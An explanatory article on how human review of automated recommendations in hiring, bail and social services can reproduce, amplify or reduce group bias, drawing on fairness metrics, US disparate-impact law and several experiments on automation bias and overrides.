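# How human oversight of automated decisions can reproduce or amplify bias

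## Automated recommendations, human review and how bias is measured

Employers, lenders and public agencies use software to assess how well a candidate fits a vacancy, how likely a borrower is to repay, or whether a benefit claim needs a closer look. Often the software only makes a recommendation, which may be a score, a rank or a yes or no. A person, called the reviewer, sees the recommendation and can accept or change it. A final decision that differs from the recommendation is called an override. One common reason for having a reviewer is to catch discrimination in the software's recommendations. In some studies reviewers made outcomes fairer, and in others they left the bias in place or added their own.

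### One application, from past data to final decision

When a woman applies for an accounting job at a company that ranks applicants with software, much of what happens to her application depends on choices that people at the company or its software supplier made before she wrote it.

A company that wants software to identify good employees has to choose something measurable for it to predict, such as sales or punctuality. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, uses punctuality as an example. In its example, poorer people live further from the city centre and arrive late more often because of traffic and unreliable trains. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average, a model that predicts lateness will rank them lower, even if they outperform their colleagues at everything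 else. This harm comes from the choice of target and can occur even when the attendance records are accurate.

A model can also learn bias from the past cases it is trained on. Training adjusts the model until its output matches those cases, so if they are old human decisions, it will reproduce the prejudice in them. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a British medical school that, in the 1980s, built a program to sort applications using admission files from earlier years. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background because the earlier selectors had done so. A British medical journal wrote that it was "merely reflecting that already in the system". The sample can also be unrepresentative. If police have stopped people with an immigrant background more often than others, police records over-represent them, and a model trained on those records will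 overstate their share of crime.

Developers also choose the features, which are the facts about each applicant that the model uses. Even if they leave out the applicant's sex, other features may reveal it, often several at once.

When a company uses a model to score applicants, it has to turn the scores into a shortlist, and where it cuts the list can change the gap between groups. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) examines this at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. The model there compares the text of a job advertisement with each CV in a database of more than 180,000 and shows recruiters the 100 best matches. Women were under-represented in the full list of 100, but somewhat less so near the top.

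For each vacancy, a Jobindex recruiter then views about 106 CVs on average, clicks on 24 for more detail and contacts 23 candidates. Each of these steps can add or remove bias. Reviewers may follow the software too readily (automation bias), or override it more often for one group than for another. Zuiderveen Borgesius cites a warning that people may "rubber stamp" a recommendation because they lack time, context or skill, and adds that people may also follow the computer to minimise their own responsibility.

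The outcome of the final decision may become training data for the next model. Jobindex trained its recommendation model on the positive and negative replies of candidates whom its recruiters had contacted, so the data included no replies from candidates whom the recruiters had not contacted.

### When the reviewer comes in

People use "human review" to describe quite different arrangements. Kaya and Bogers borrow a classification in which a person is "in the loop", "on the loop" or "out of the loop".

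In a human-in-the-loop system, a person takes part in every decision. Jobindex works this way, and its recruiters bear the final responsibility for whom they contact. But a recruiter who views about a hundred CVs out of 180,000 has no chance to correct a low score on a CV that never appeared on the screen. A reviewer who sees only the shortlist can reject people the software wrongly favoured but cannot help those it wrongly dropped. Jobindex recruiters can also run their own searches, which reduces this problem.

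A person "on the loop" supervises a running system and steps in when something looks wrong, as operators of industrial robots do. In hiring, this would be a manager who reads monthly totals while the software sends out the rejections. No human looks at individual applications, but the manager is better placed than a case-by-case reviewer to notice if the software rejects women twice as often as men.

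When humans are out of the loop, the software acts alone, as collision-detection systems do because people react too slowly. Many systems that make decisions about people add review on appeal, in which a person looks at the case if the applicant objects. This can introduce bias when one group appeals less often than another. Suppose the software wrongly rejects 100 men and 100 women, half of the men and a fifth of the women appeal, and every appeal succeeds. Fifty men and eighty women remain wrongly rejected. The reviewer handled each appeal correctly, but the process created a gap between men and women that was not in the software's errors.

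### Why people want a reviewer

One reason for human review is that a reviewer can ask whether an applicant spent an eighteen-month gap in their CV caring for a dying parent or travelling, which a model cannot infer from the gap alone. Another is that it makes a named person accountable for the decision.

The third reason is contestability, meaning that the applicant can demand reasons and argue with them. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, warns that automated screening can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) asks of any screening device whether it measures what the job requires. An applicant can at least put that question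 to a reviewer, but the reviewer may not be able to answer it, because a reviewer who doesn't understand how a score was produced can explain only the decision to accept it.

None of these reasons depends on reviewers being less prejudiced than software, and there is plenty of evidence of prejudice in human hiring. Kaya and Bogers list studies in which recruiters judging otherwise identical CVs favoured male names over female ones and white-sounding names over African-American ones. Adding a reviewer may therefore introduce bias as well as help to catch it.

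### The terms

A protected attribute is a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination. Sex is one, so the company may not reject the accountant because she is a woman.

A proxy is a feature, or combination of features, that lets someone infer a protected attribute, partly or wholly. First names are a very good proxy for sex. Kaya and Bogers assigned a gender to CVs from the first name alone. Their method gave an answer in 94.5% of test cases, and in those cases its F1 score (a standard measure of accuracy) was 99.25 out of 100.

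Label bias is systematic error against one group in the outcomes a model learns to predict. If managers rate women's work lower than equally good work by men, a model trained on those ratings will score women too low.

In US law, disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, as when an employer deducts points from every female applicant. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule falls harder on a protected group without adequate justification. The standard example is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). As the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) recounts, the employer required a high school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements had a disparate impact on Black applicants and employees, and neither was significantly related to job performance. European lawyers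 use the similar but not identical terms direct and indirect discrimination. A single reviewed decision can involve both disparate impact and disparate treatment if the software applies a neutral rule with a disparate impact and the reviewer then waives the rule only for men.

### Measuring the gap

The simplest measure is the selection-rate ratio: the share of one group that gets the favourable decision, divided by the share of the comparison group. If $s_a$ of the $n_a$ people in the first group get the favourable decision, and $s_b$ of the $n_b$ people in the comparison group, the ratio is

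$$\frac{s_a/n_a}{s_b/n_b}$$

The EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on its hiring guidelines gives an example in which an employer hires 48 of 80 white applicants, or 60%, and 12 of 40 Black applicants, or 30%. The ratio of the Black applicants' hiring rate to the white applicants' rate is 30/60, or 0.50. A ratio of 1 would mean the rates were equal.

US agencies adopted a yardstick for such figures in 1978, in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under this "80% rule", or "four-fifths rule", a ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, the guidelines' name for a substantially different selection rate. The 0.50 above falls well short. The EEOC describes the rule as a rule of thumb for keeping enforcement agencies' attention on serious discrepancies, and its own examples show how the rule can mislead in both directions:

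- An employer selects 3 of 20 men and 1 of 10 women. The ratio is 0.67, but the numbers are tiny, and choosing one more woman in place of a man would reverse the gap.
- A ban on applicants with an arrest record disqualifies 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic whites. The pass rates are 90% and 96%, so the ratio is a comfortable 0.94. Yet Hispanic people are two and a half times as likely to fail, and in a large enough sample the agencies would treat this as adverse impact.

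Under the guidelines (EEOC, 2024), if the whole selection process shows no adverse impact, the agencies will not usually expect the employer to examine its components. If software produces a ratio of 0.65 but human reviewers raise the final ratio to 0.85, the software would normally receive no scrutiny, and the employer would have little legal reason to fix it.

The rule may not survive in US regulation. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the US government on law, called the guidelines unconstitutional, arguing that liability for effects alone pushes employers into race-based decisions. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports that the commission voted 2–1 to rescind them on 8 December 2026, but NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) covers that day's meeting without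 mentioning the vote. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) reminded employers that liability for disparate impact comes from the statute, not the guidelines. Researchers outside the US also use 80% as a reference line. Kaya and Bogers use it for illustration but caution that a figure from American practice may not suit Europe.

### Why unequal rates do not settle the matter

We can add an invented detail to the example of the employer who hired 60% of white and 30% of Black applicants. The job requires a certificate, which 60 of the 80 white applicants and 15 of the 40 Black applicants hold, and everyone hired has one. Among certificate holders, the employer hired 48 of 60 white applicants and 12 of 15 Black applicants, which is 80% in both cases. The selection-rate ratio conditional on qualifications uses the same formula as before, but all four numbers count only qualified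 applicants. Here it is 1.0, compared with 0.50 for the plain ratio.

The right number to use depends on whether the job can be done without the certificate. If it can't, the gap arose before anyone applied. If it can, the requirement itself is the problem, and controlling for the certificate leaves that problem out of the calculation.

US courts argue about much the same thing. The Office of Legal Counsel summarises the statute's three steps. First, the complaining party shows that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer may then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the complaining party can win by identifying an equally effective alternative that has less impact and that the employer refuses to adopt. *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) concerned an Alaskan salmon cannery where the cannery workers were mostly non-white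 and the other staff were mostly white. The Supreme Court held that these raw percentages were not enough to begin such a claim.

The meaning of "conditional" also needs checking in research papers. Kaya and Bogers report conditional ratios, but their main results condition on every CV that was online that month, whether or not the candidate was qualified. Their figures are therefore closer to the plain ratio, and some of the gap they find may reflect differences in training or occupation.

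Another standard is equal error rates, which requires the process to make mistakes equally often for each group. Among applicants who would have done the job well, for example, it must reject the same share of women as of men. Suppose 60 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 female applicants would do well. A process that selects exactly those 90 people has an error rate of zero for both groups, but its selection-rate ratio is 0.50. It would have to make mistakes to bring the ratio to 1. Error rates are harder to measure than selection rates because an employer rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have performed, and where label bias is present, the record of who did well is itself wrong.

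### Reproducing, amplifying and hiding bias

Given a measure of bias, one can assess a reviewer's effect by comparing the gap between groups in the recommendations with the gap in the final decisions.

Human review reproduces bias if the final gap equals the software's gap, and amplifies it if the final gap is larger. It hides bias if a gap remains but people can no longer see it or trace it to its source. Suppose the software recommends 50% of men and 35% of women for interview, a ratio of 0.70. If the reviewers also invite 50% and 35%, they reproduce the bias. If they invite 50% and 30%, the ratio falls to 0.60 and they amplify it. Reviewers can also shrink the gap. At Jobindex, in the 37,070 vacancies where recruiters looked at the recommendations, contacting the top-ranked candidates automatically would have given a ratio of women to men of 0.71, while the recruiters' actual choices gave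 0.85. Part of that improvement came from candidates the recruiters found through their own searches. Among those they picked from the software's list, the ratio was 0.79.

Comparing bias in the recommendations with bias in the final decisions requires the same measure and the same pool of people. If the recommendations favour 60% of men and 42% of women, and the final decisions favour 30% and 20%, the difference shrinks from 18 percentage points to 10, but the ratio of the women's rate to the men's falls from 0.70 to 0.67, which is further from equality. Reviewers may also change individual outcomes without changing the gap, for example by overturning ten recommendations against women and ten in favour of women.

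Missing records can hide any remaining gap or its source. A company that stores only final decisions, not the recommendations, cannot tell whether a gap came from the software or from the staff who signed off on it. Data on protected attributes may also be missing, sometimes because of an attempt at fairness. Jobindex stopped asking new job seekers for their age and gender in 2021, and removed names and photos from the search results, so that recruiters could not take them into account. Kaya and Bogers then had to guess gender from first names to check for a gap. The EEOC's vote on 8 December 2026 to stop collecting large employers' annual figures on the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers raises the same difficulty on a national scale. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, argues that the figures may encourage employers to discriminate and that investigators can still subpoena them. According to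 NPR, the figures were seldom enough to prove discrimination, but they were often among the first things investigators looked at.

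## Why reviewers follow biased recommendations

A reviewer can correct a biased recommendation only by overriding it, and many reviewers seldom do. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it enough, even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers described this bias in aviation and health care long before employers used software to rank CVs.

### How automation bias works

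Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on automation bias and on complacency, which is poor monitoring of a machine that usually works. Researchers had mostly treated the two separately, and Parasuraman and Manzey proposed a single account based on attention. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. For example, a recruiter with forty CVs to read before lunch, all scored by software, cannot study each one closely. If the recruiter also has phone calls to return, which is a manual task, the scored CVs get less attention.

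The score also works as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. To a reviewer, an eighteen-month gap in a CV looks like a minor detail if the candidate scored 82, but like the reason for the low score if the candidate scored 41.

Recruiters who have already seen the software's recommendation search less for evidence against it. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) cites research showing that people need less evidence to accept a hypothesis than to reject it. The paper adds that a single summary score may make this worse by drawing attention away from the details behind it. Recruiters can then make commission errors, in which they act on a wrong recommendation, for example by rejecting a good candidate who received a low score. They can also make omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the software did not flag it.

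Finally, following a recommendation is easier to justify than overriding it. A recruiter who follows the ranking can point to it if the new employee turns out badly, but one who overrides it has to explain why.

A reviewer can follow biased recommendations without being prejudiced. If the software scores women too low, a busy recruiter with no particular views about women will pass the low scores on.

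### An experiment with racially biased advice

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how far people follow biased recommendations. They asked each participant, recruited online in the United States, to choose candidates for four jobs. They analyzed 1,526 of these choices, made by 528 people.

For each job, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Two of the candidates were White, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's assigned comparison. Names and memberships of student and heritage associations signalled race. All four were qualified. To match them for quality, the researchers had a language model write eight work histories per job, asked 40 other people to rate them, and kept the four with the most similar ratings. The fifth candidate, whose work history belonged to a different occupation,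 was an attention check. The advice never favoured him, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant picked him.

Half of the 16 occupations were high-status, such as nurse practitioner and construction manager, and half were low-status, such as housekeeper and usher. The researchers simulated the advice. Participants saw no advice for their first job, then neutral, moderately biased and severely biased advice for the other three, in random order. Severely biased advice recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. Moderately biased advice favoured either White candidates or the other group, about as often as three real language models had favoured White candidates when the researchers used them to rank CVs.

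The table shows how often the advice favoured White candidates and the predicted chance that participants did.

| Advice | High-status jobs: advice | High-status jobs: participants | Low-status jobs: advice | Low-status jobs: participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate, for White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate, against them | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
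| Severe, for White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe, against them | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Participants copied moderate bias in the advice almost exactly, and the small differences were not statistically significant. Their decisions were slightly less biased than the advice only when its bias was severe.

The 90% is easy to misread. Participants picked three people from four qualified candidates, so the result was always two White candidates and one other, or the reverse. "Favouring White candidates" means choosing two of them, and one changed pick is enough to flip the outcome. If $p$ is the chance of that, each White candidate gets an interview with probability $(1+p)/2$ and each non-White candidate with probability $(2-p)/2$. The selection-rate ratio of non-White to White candidates is therefore

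$$\frac{2-p}{1+p}$$

For high-status jobs, this gives 1.01 without advice, 0.71 with advice moderately biased toward White candidates, and 0.58 with advice severely biased toward them. Always following the advice would have given 0.50. The moderate figure is more worrying because that bias came from real models and would take a fair process below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80.

Some participants were influenced more than they realised. Even those who called the recommendations poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates for high-status jobs when the recommendations were severely biased against them. Among people who said the recommendations were unimportant to them, severe bias that matched the usual stereotypes, favouring White candidates for high-status jobs and others for low-status ones, shifted choices by only 4 points on average. Equally severe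 bias against the stereotypes shifted their choices by 49 points. Wilson and colleagues suggest that bias matching the stereotypes is more obvious and so easier to resist.

The main difficulty in applying this result to real hiring is that participants lost nothing by following the advice. The four candidates were about equally good, so a participant with no reason to prefer one could sensibly use the recommendation to break the tie. The experiment shows that biased advice can decide close calls, which are common near the bottom of any shortlist, but it does not show that people would pass over a clearly better candidate because the software recommended someone else.

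The participants also had little chance of spotting the bias. Randomly choosing two people from two White and two non-White candidates produces a pair of the same race a third of the time. Each participant saw severely biased advice for only one job, so even an attentive participant could have taken it for a coincidence.

The participants were paid online recruits who had no employer to answer to and would not have to work with the person they chose, and all the candidates were men. Prior hiring experience did not significantly change the results, but when asked how much they had, participants most often answered "a small amount". Of 2,300 original trials, the researchers dropped 345 because participants chose the unqualified candidate and another 429 because of an error in how often the advice recommended each group. The first exclusion probably left reviewers who were more careful than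 the full group recruited.

### When reviewers can see that the advice is wrong

Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, used a task with right answers. Online workers read eight real professional biographies, four from each of two occupations that software often confuses, and had to pick the four from one occupation, such as the surgeons from a mix of surgeons and physicians. Some workers had no help. Others saw recommendations from a deep neural network, from a simpler "bag of words" model that relies on which words appear in a text, or from coin flips. The screen looked the same whatever the source.

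The researchers measured bias as the share of women in the target occupation whom the workers correctly picked, minus the same share for men. On the surgeon task, the bag-of-words model favoured men by 16 percentage points. Workers without help favoured men by 6 points, which was not statistically significant. Workers who saw the model's advice favoured men by 16 points, as much as the model did.

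On the paralegal task, workers who used the neural network's advice were instead less biased than unaided workers. The network favoured women by 11 points and unaided workers favoured them by 9, but workers using its advice favoured them by only 3, which was not significant. The paper's text describes the network as unbiased, but the paper's table marks significant gaps in three of the six tasks. If the table is right, workers and network together were fairer than either alone, which deference can't explain. Some of this may be noise, since workers who saw coin-flip advice on the surgeon task favoured men by a significant 13 points, although the coin flips had no significant lean.

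Workers were also more selective about which advice they followed than Wilson's participants were. Unaided, they correctly identified between 52% and 61% of the target candidates, depending on the occupation, and the range was the same with coin-flip advice. But they followed the bag-of-words model in 70% to 81% of the cases where it was wrong, compared with 50% to 66% for the neural network. Peng and colleagues suggest that people found the simpler model's choices easier to understand. This is a guess, since workers saw only the recommendations, not how either model reached them.

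Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach found even weaker deference. They gave 260 people algorithmic scores for job applicants and let them edit the scores. One group saw scores biased by ethnic background, and the other saw unbiased ones. When asked directly, about 60% of the group shown biased scores had not noticed the bias. Yet that group changed more scores than the other. One plausible reason is that people can notice and correct different scores for two similarly qualified applicants without realising that the lower scores keep going to the same group. Participants with more negative attitudes towards the applicants' group were more likely to miss the bias.

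The three experiments gave reviewers different information to check the recommendations against. Wilson's participants saw four equally good CVs, with nothing to suggest that a recommendation was mistaken, and they followed the recommendations closely. In the other two experiments, the biographies or qualifications could contradict the software's recommendations, and participants used that information, though unevenly.

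### How software quality affects attention

If people ration their attention, they should check good software less than bad software. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, sets this out in a small model. A candidate is either good or not, and a share $p$ of candidates are good. The software gives a score $s$ between 0 and 1, and a number $a$ describes its precision: at $a=1$ the score is pure noise, and higher values make it more informative. After seeing the score, the reviewer's estimate of the chance that the candidate is good is

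$$P(\text{good}\mid s)=\frac{s^{a-1}p}{s^{a-1}p+(1-s)^{a-1}(1-p)}$$

The reviewer can find out for certain with an amount of effort $C$, which is worthwhile only if the estimate lies between $C$ and $1-C$. Suppose half the candidates are good, the score is 0.7 and $C$ is 0.2. With $a=2$ the estimate is 0.70, so the reviewer checks and gets the right answer. With $a=3$ the software is better, but the decision is worse, because the estimate is 0.84 and the reviewer accepts the recommendation unchecked, which will be wrong about 16% of the time. Perfect software would produce perfect decisions, so in this model joint accuracy falls and then rises as the software improves.

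Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 applications for a software engineering job on mathematical ability alone. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so each had a correct answer. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy. Some worked without software, while the rest had software that was right about 75%, 85% or almost 100% of the time, and they knew how accurate theirs was. The main results cover the last 32 applications, which came after a practice phase with feedback.

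Recruiters without software spent about 20 seconds on each application. Those with the 85% software spent about the same time, while those with the 75% software spent about 10 seconds more. So the better software reduced effort only compared with the weaker software. Recruiters clicked open about eight sections per application, with no significant difference between the groups. They followed the 85% software in about 74% of cases and the 75% software in about 53%.

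The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. Recruiters without software were right 72% of the time. The lower-quality software raised that by about 3 percentage points and the higher-quality software by about 2, a difference that is far from statistically significant. The difference is marginally significant only on a ten-point scale that also counts recruiters' confidence. Dell'Acqua's figures don't support the claim in Ethan Mollick's popular book *Co-Intelligence*, quoted by Collins (2024) in *Human-AI collaboration*, that recruiters with high-quality software decide worse than recruiters with none.

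The results also don't quite fit the title's image of sleeping recruiters. Recruiters with software that was 85% accurate were right about 74% of the time. If they had accepted every recommendation, they would have been right about 85% of the time, so their overrides lowered accuracy overall.

The experiment did not measure gaps between groups, so its relevance to bias is indirect. An employer might install software that is accurate overall but makes most of its mistakes about one group. If reviewers spend less time checking accurate software, they will have less chance to catch those mistakes.

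### Nominal review in Polish job centres

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into profiles that determined what help they could apply for. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights, a clerk interviewed each person at a computer, each entry received a score from 0 to 8, and the final calculation determined the profile.

The software's official aim was to standardise assessments across the country. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* recounts that critics had said the earlier system was opaque, left a lot to individual clerks' discretion and varied from place to place. The earlier system also tended to give the most skilled people first access to help, a practice called creaming.

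The clerks who reviewed the profile could accept or refuse it, and the original plan gave them the final say. But the labour ministry also wanted uniform decisions, and every override made them less uniform. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics indicated that clerks overrode the result in just under 1 in 100 cases. They accepted the rest mostly because they lacked the time to consider cases in detail, but also because they feared repercussions from supervisors.

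A low override rate limits how much reviewers can have corrected, but it does not by itself prove that review failed, because reviewers should seldom override excellent recommendations. Suppose the software put 10% of people in the wrong profile. Clerks who changed 1% of results fixed at most a tenth of those errors, even if every override was right. They also could not have removed much of the software's bias, unless it had very little to begin with. The override rate may understate the clerks' influence, however, because they conducted the interviews and could have affected a profile through the answers they entered, which would not have been recorded as an override.

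Unlike the experiments, the Polish case involved real workloads and supervisors. Automation bias in the psychological sense may have had little to do with why clerks accepted the profiles. A clerk with a queue outside and a supervisor who dislikes exceptions will accept a profile even when they suspect it is wrong, and training them to think more critically would not change that.

### What might reduce deference

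If reviewers anchor on the recommendation, it might help to have them write down their own judgement before they see it. Employers would also have a record of how often reviewers changed their minds after seeing the recommendation. None of the experiments above tested this. Wilson's participants and Dell'Acqua's recruiters did start without advice, but they judged different candidates once they had it. Recording first judgements could also increase bias where reviewers are more biased than the software, because it gives their first impressions more weight.

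The evidence on how to word the advice is better. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, recruited 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts for an online experiment. Participants read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. They were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether he was Black or white and whether the summary mentioned that he was Muslim.

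One group received no advice. The others saw advice from a language model, either a version the researchers had deliberately biased or one they had not. The biased version suggested calling the police much more often for Black and Muslim men. The advice was either prescriptive, telling participants what to do ("our model thinks you should call for police help"), or descriptive, only flagging a risk of violence and leaving the response to them.

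Both clinicians and non-experts called the police significantly more often for Black and Muslim men when given biased prescriptive advice, but not when given no advice. With the biased advice, the odds that clinicians would call the police were 1.54 times as high for Black men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention. At odds 1.54 times as high, if clinicians called the police for 30% of white men, they would do so for about 40% of Black men in the same situation. The corresponding odds ratios for non-experts were 1.55 and 1.72, so clinical experience gave no clear protection against the biased advice.

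With biased descriptive advice, none of these gaps was significant. The clearest evidence that the wording mattered is how often people followed the advice. When biased prescriptive advice recommended calling the police, clinicians' odds of doing so were 2.82 times as high as when it did not. With biased descriptive advice, the odds ratio was 0.87, statistically indistinguishable from no effect. The evidence on the racial gap is less certain because Adam and colleagues analysed each group separately, and for clinicians judging Black men the 95% confidence intervals overlap considerably (1.06 to 2.25 with prescriptive advice, 0.76 to 1.65 with descriptive advice).

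Presenting advice as descriptive flags also made good advice less effective. Unbiased prescriptive advice to call the police multiplied non-experts' odds of doing so by 2.87, but unbiased flags had no significant effect on them. Unbiased flags did raise clinicians' odds, by a factor of 1.57. Descriptive advice seems to have protected non-experts from bias mainly because they ignored it. An employer that used flags would therefore lose some of the benefit of accurate software.

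A flag is not neutral either. *Owning Decisions*, a philosophical paper on decision-support software, argues that even descriptive systems can favour certain goals and values. In the hotline experiment, someone chose to flag the risk of violence by the caller rather than, say, the danger that a police visit would pose to him.

Wilson and colleagues tested another possible remedy. In half of their design, participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates. This timed sorting task, which employers sometimes use in bias training, measured how strongly participants associated race with social status. According to the paper's summary, taking the test first can raise the selection of candidates who don't fit the stereotype by 13%. The results only weakly support using the test this way. Task order interacted significantly with job status, but no individual before-and-after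 comparison was significant, and test scores did not predict people's choices. Because the interaction was with job status rather than the software's advice, it does not show that the test helped anyone resist a biased recommendation.

Giving reviewers more time may help. Kaya and Bogers found that more deliberation by recruiters at Jobindex was associated with fairer outcomes for women and men. They observed recruiters at work without controlling how long they took, so other differences between vacancies could explain part of the pattern. Still, Jobindex recruiters differ from the Polish clerks in ways an employer can copy: their job is to choose candidates, and they can search beyond the software's list when they don't like the options.

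## How overrides add bias or remove it

When reviewers accept every recommendation, the final decisions have the same bias as the software. Overrides can widen or narrow the gap between groups, depending on whose recommendations reviewers change and in which direction.

### The arithmetic of overrides

Reviewers can reject people the software recommended, and they can rescue people it turned down. Let $s$ be the share of a group that the software recommends, $r$ the share of those favourable recommendations that reviewers reject, and $u$ the share of unfavourable recommendations that they overturn. The share of the group that ends up with a favourable decision is

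$$s(1-r)+(1-s)u$$

The first term counts the people whom the software recommended and the reviewers accepted. The second counts the people whom the software did not recommend but the reviewers accepted. The table shows two invented cases in which the favourable decision is an invitation to interview.

| | Case 1: women | Case 1: men | Case 2: women | Case 2: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software recommends ($s$) | 50% | 50% | 30% | 50% |
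| Reviewers reject, of those recommended ($r$) | 20% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Reviewers rescue, of those turned down ($u$) | 5% | 15% | 20% | 5% |
| Final rate | 42.5% | 52.5% | 42.5% | 47.5% |
| Recommendations overridden, in total | 12.5% | 12.5% | 15.5% | 7.5% |

In case 1 the software treats women and men alike, and the reviewers create the whole gap, lowering the selection-rate ratio from 1 to 0.81. In case 2 the software favours men, with a ratio of 0.60, and the reviewers raise it to 0.89.

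The bottom row shows that a single number can mislead an employer monitoring overrides. In case 1, reviewers changed the same share of recommendations for women as for men, but 80% of the changes for women went against the applicant, compared with 40% for men. In case 2, reviewers overrode recommendations for women twice as often as those for men, yet the outcome was fairer.

Reviewers who see only a shortlist can do little to correct a disparity. They never see the people the software turned down, so $u$ in the formula is zero and they can only reject people it recommended. To raise the 0.60 in case 2 to 1, they would have to reject 40% of the recommended men and none of the recommended women.

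Reviewers can even narrow a gap without noticing it. If $r$ and $u$ are the same for both groups, the difference between the final rates is

$$(s_a-s_b)(1-r-u)$$

With $r$ and $u$ both at 10%, the 20-point gap in case 2 shrinks to 16 points. Overriding 10% of recommendations at random would have the same effect, so a narrower gap is not enough to show that reviewers recognised unfair recommendations. They may only have added noise, which denies some good candidates an interview.

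### Overrides that run against one group

An experiment on bail produced a pattern very similar to the one in case 1. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 554 US online workers to estimate the chance that a defendant, if released before trial, would commit a crime or fail to appear in court. Each worker judged 25 people from a pool of 500 real defendants whose later behaviour was on record. The profiles gave the defendant's age, type of offence, criminal record, race and gender. Some workers also saw a risk score from a model that used everything in the profile except race and gender.

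Workers who saw the score overrode it equally often for Black and white defendants, but their overrides were less favorable to Black defendants. They left the score unchanged in 40.8% of predictions for each group. For Black defendants, they raised it in 30.0% of predictions and lowered it in 29.2%. For white defendants, they raised it in 22.0% and lowered it in 37.2%.

Race did not significantly predict how workers changed the model's scores once Green and Chen controlled for the rest of the defendant's profile. Workers tended to raise the score of anyone who was young, faced a violent charge, had a longer record or had missed court before. Black defendants in the data had more prior arrests, convictions and missed court dates on average. The model had already used all of these facts, so the workers were counting them a second time. A recruiter can make the same mistake without considering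 an applicant's sex, by marking the applicant down for a career gap that the software has already penalized.

A second comparison did find a direct role for race. Because other workers had judged the same 500 defendants without a score, Green and Chen could measure how far the score moved people. If $c$ is the average estimate without the score, $t$ the average with it and $m$ the model's own prediction, the score's influence is

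$$\frac{t-c}{m-c}$$

An influence of 0 means that people ignored the score, and 1 means that they adopted it. When the score was lower than people's unaided estimate, its influence was about 0.6 for both races. When the score was higher, it had more influence for Black defendants (0.68) than for white ones (0.54).

The effect on the estimates was modest. Higher scores raised the average estimate by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white ones, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance when the researchers averaged the predictions for each defendant. Workers who saw the score were also more accurate. Their false positive rate, the share of harmless defendants they marked as likely to offend or abscond, was 14.8%, compared with 17.7% for workers without the score, and the improvement was proportionally similar for both races. The model's own rate was 10.1%,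 so these workers would have done better to accept the score. The errors they added by overriding it fell more heavily on one group.

Judges may override risk assessments far more often than online workers do. In 2011 Kentucky required its courts to use a risk assessment in every decision about release before trial. According to Green and Chen, the assessment recommended immediate release without money bail for 90% of defendants, but the actual rate rose only to 35% and then gradually fell back. Even if the assessment had recommended release for everyone released this way, judges must have rejected at least 61% of its release recommendations. Because judges overrode the assessment so often, the gap between groups depended much more on them than on the software.

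Accounts of how Kentucky's reform affected racial gaps seem to conflict. The study that Green and Chen summarise found no effect on racial disparities. In *Better Together*, a study of child protection, Grimon and Mills (2025) cite separate work on Kentucky by Albright as evidence that people override recommendations in ways that reinforce existing bias. Both findings can be true. If judges released Black defendants less often before the reform and then used overrides to keep doing so, the racial gap would not change, even though overrides differed by race.

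Albright in Kentucky, and Stevenson and Doleac in Virginia, compared cases on either side of a cutoff in the risk score. Defendants near the cutoff differ little except in the software's recommendation, so the comparison isolates its effect on them, but it can't show how judges treat people with very high or very low scores. Not all judges' overrides are harmful. Grimon and Mills cite research by Angelova and colleagues twice, once for questionable overrides and once as evidence that experts can partly correct an algorithm's bias when they have information it lacks.

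### Following the advice that fits

Reviewers may also show selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it agrees with what they already believe about the group it concerns. They accept low scores for a group with a bad reputation, so that group's $u$ is low, but recheck low scores for other people because those scores seem odd. This can produce a gap even if the software is unbiased.

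Researchers tested the idea with predictions of teachers' performance. In the first experiment, the prediction contradicted other evidence about the teacher, and participants showed no sign of automation bias. The second experiment also found no automation bias, but it varied the teacher's ethnic background, and participants tended to follow a prediction of low performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The source of the prediction, an algorithm or a human expert, made no significant difference, so this bias seems to affect how people take advice in general, not just advice from software.

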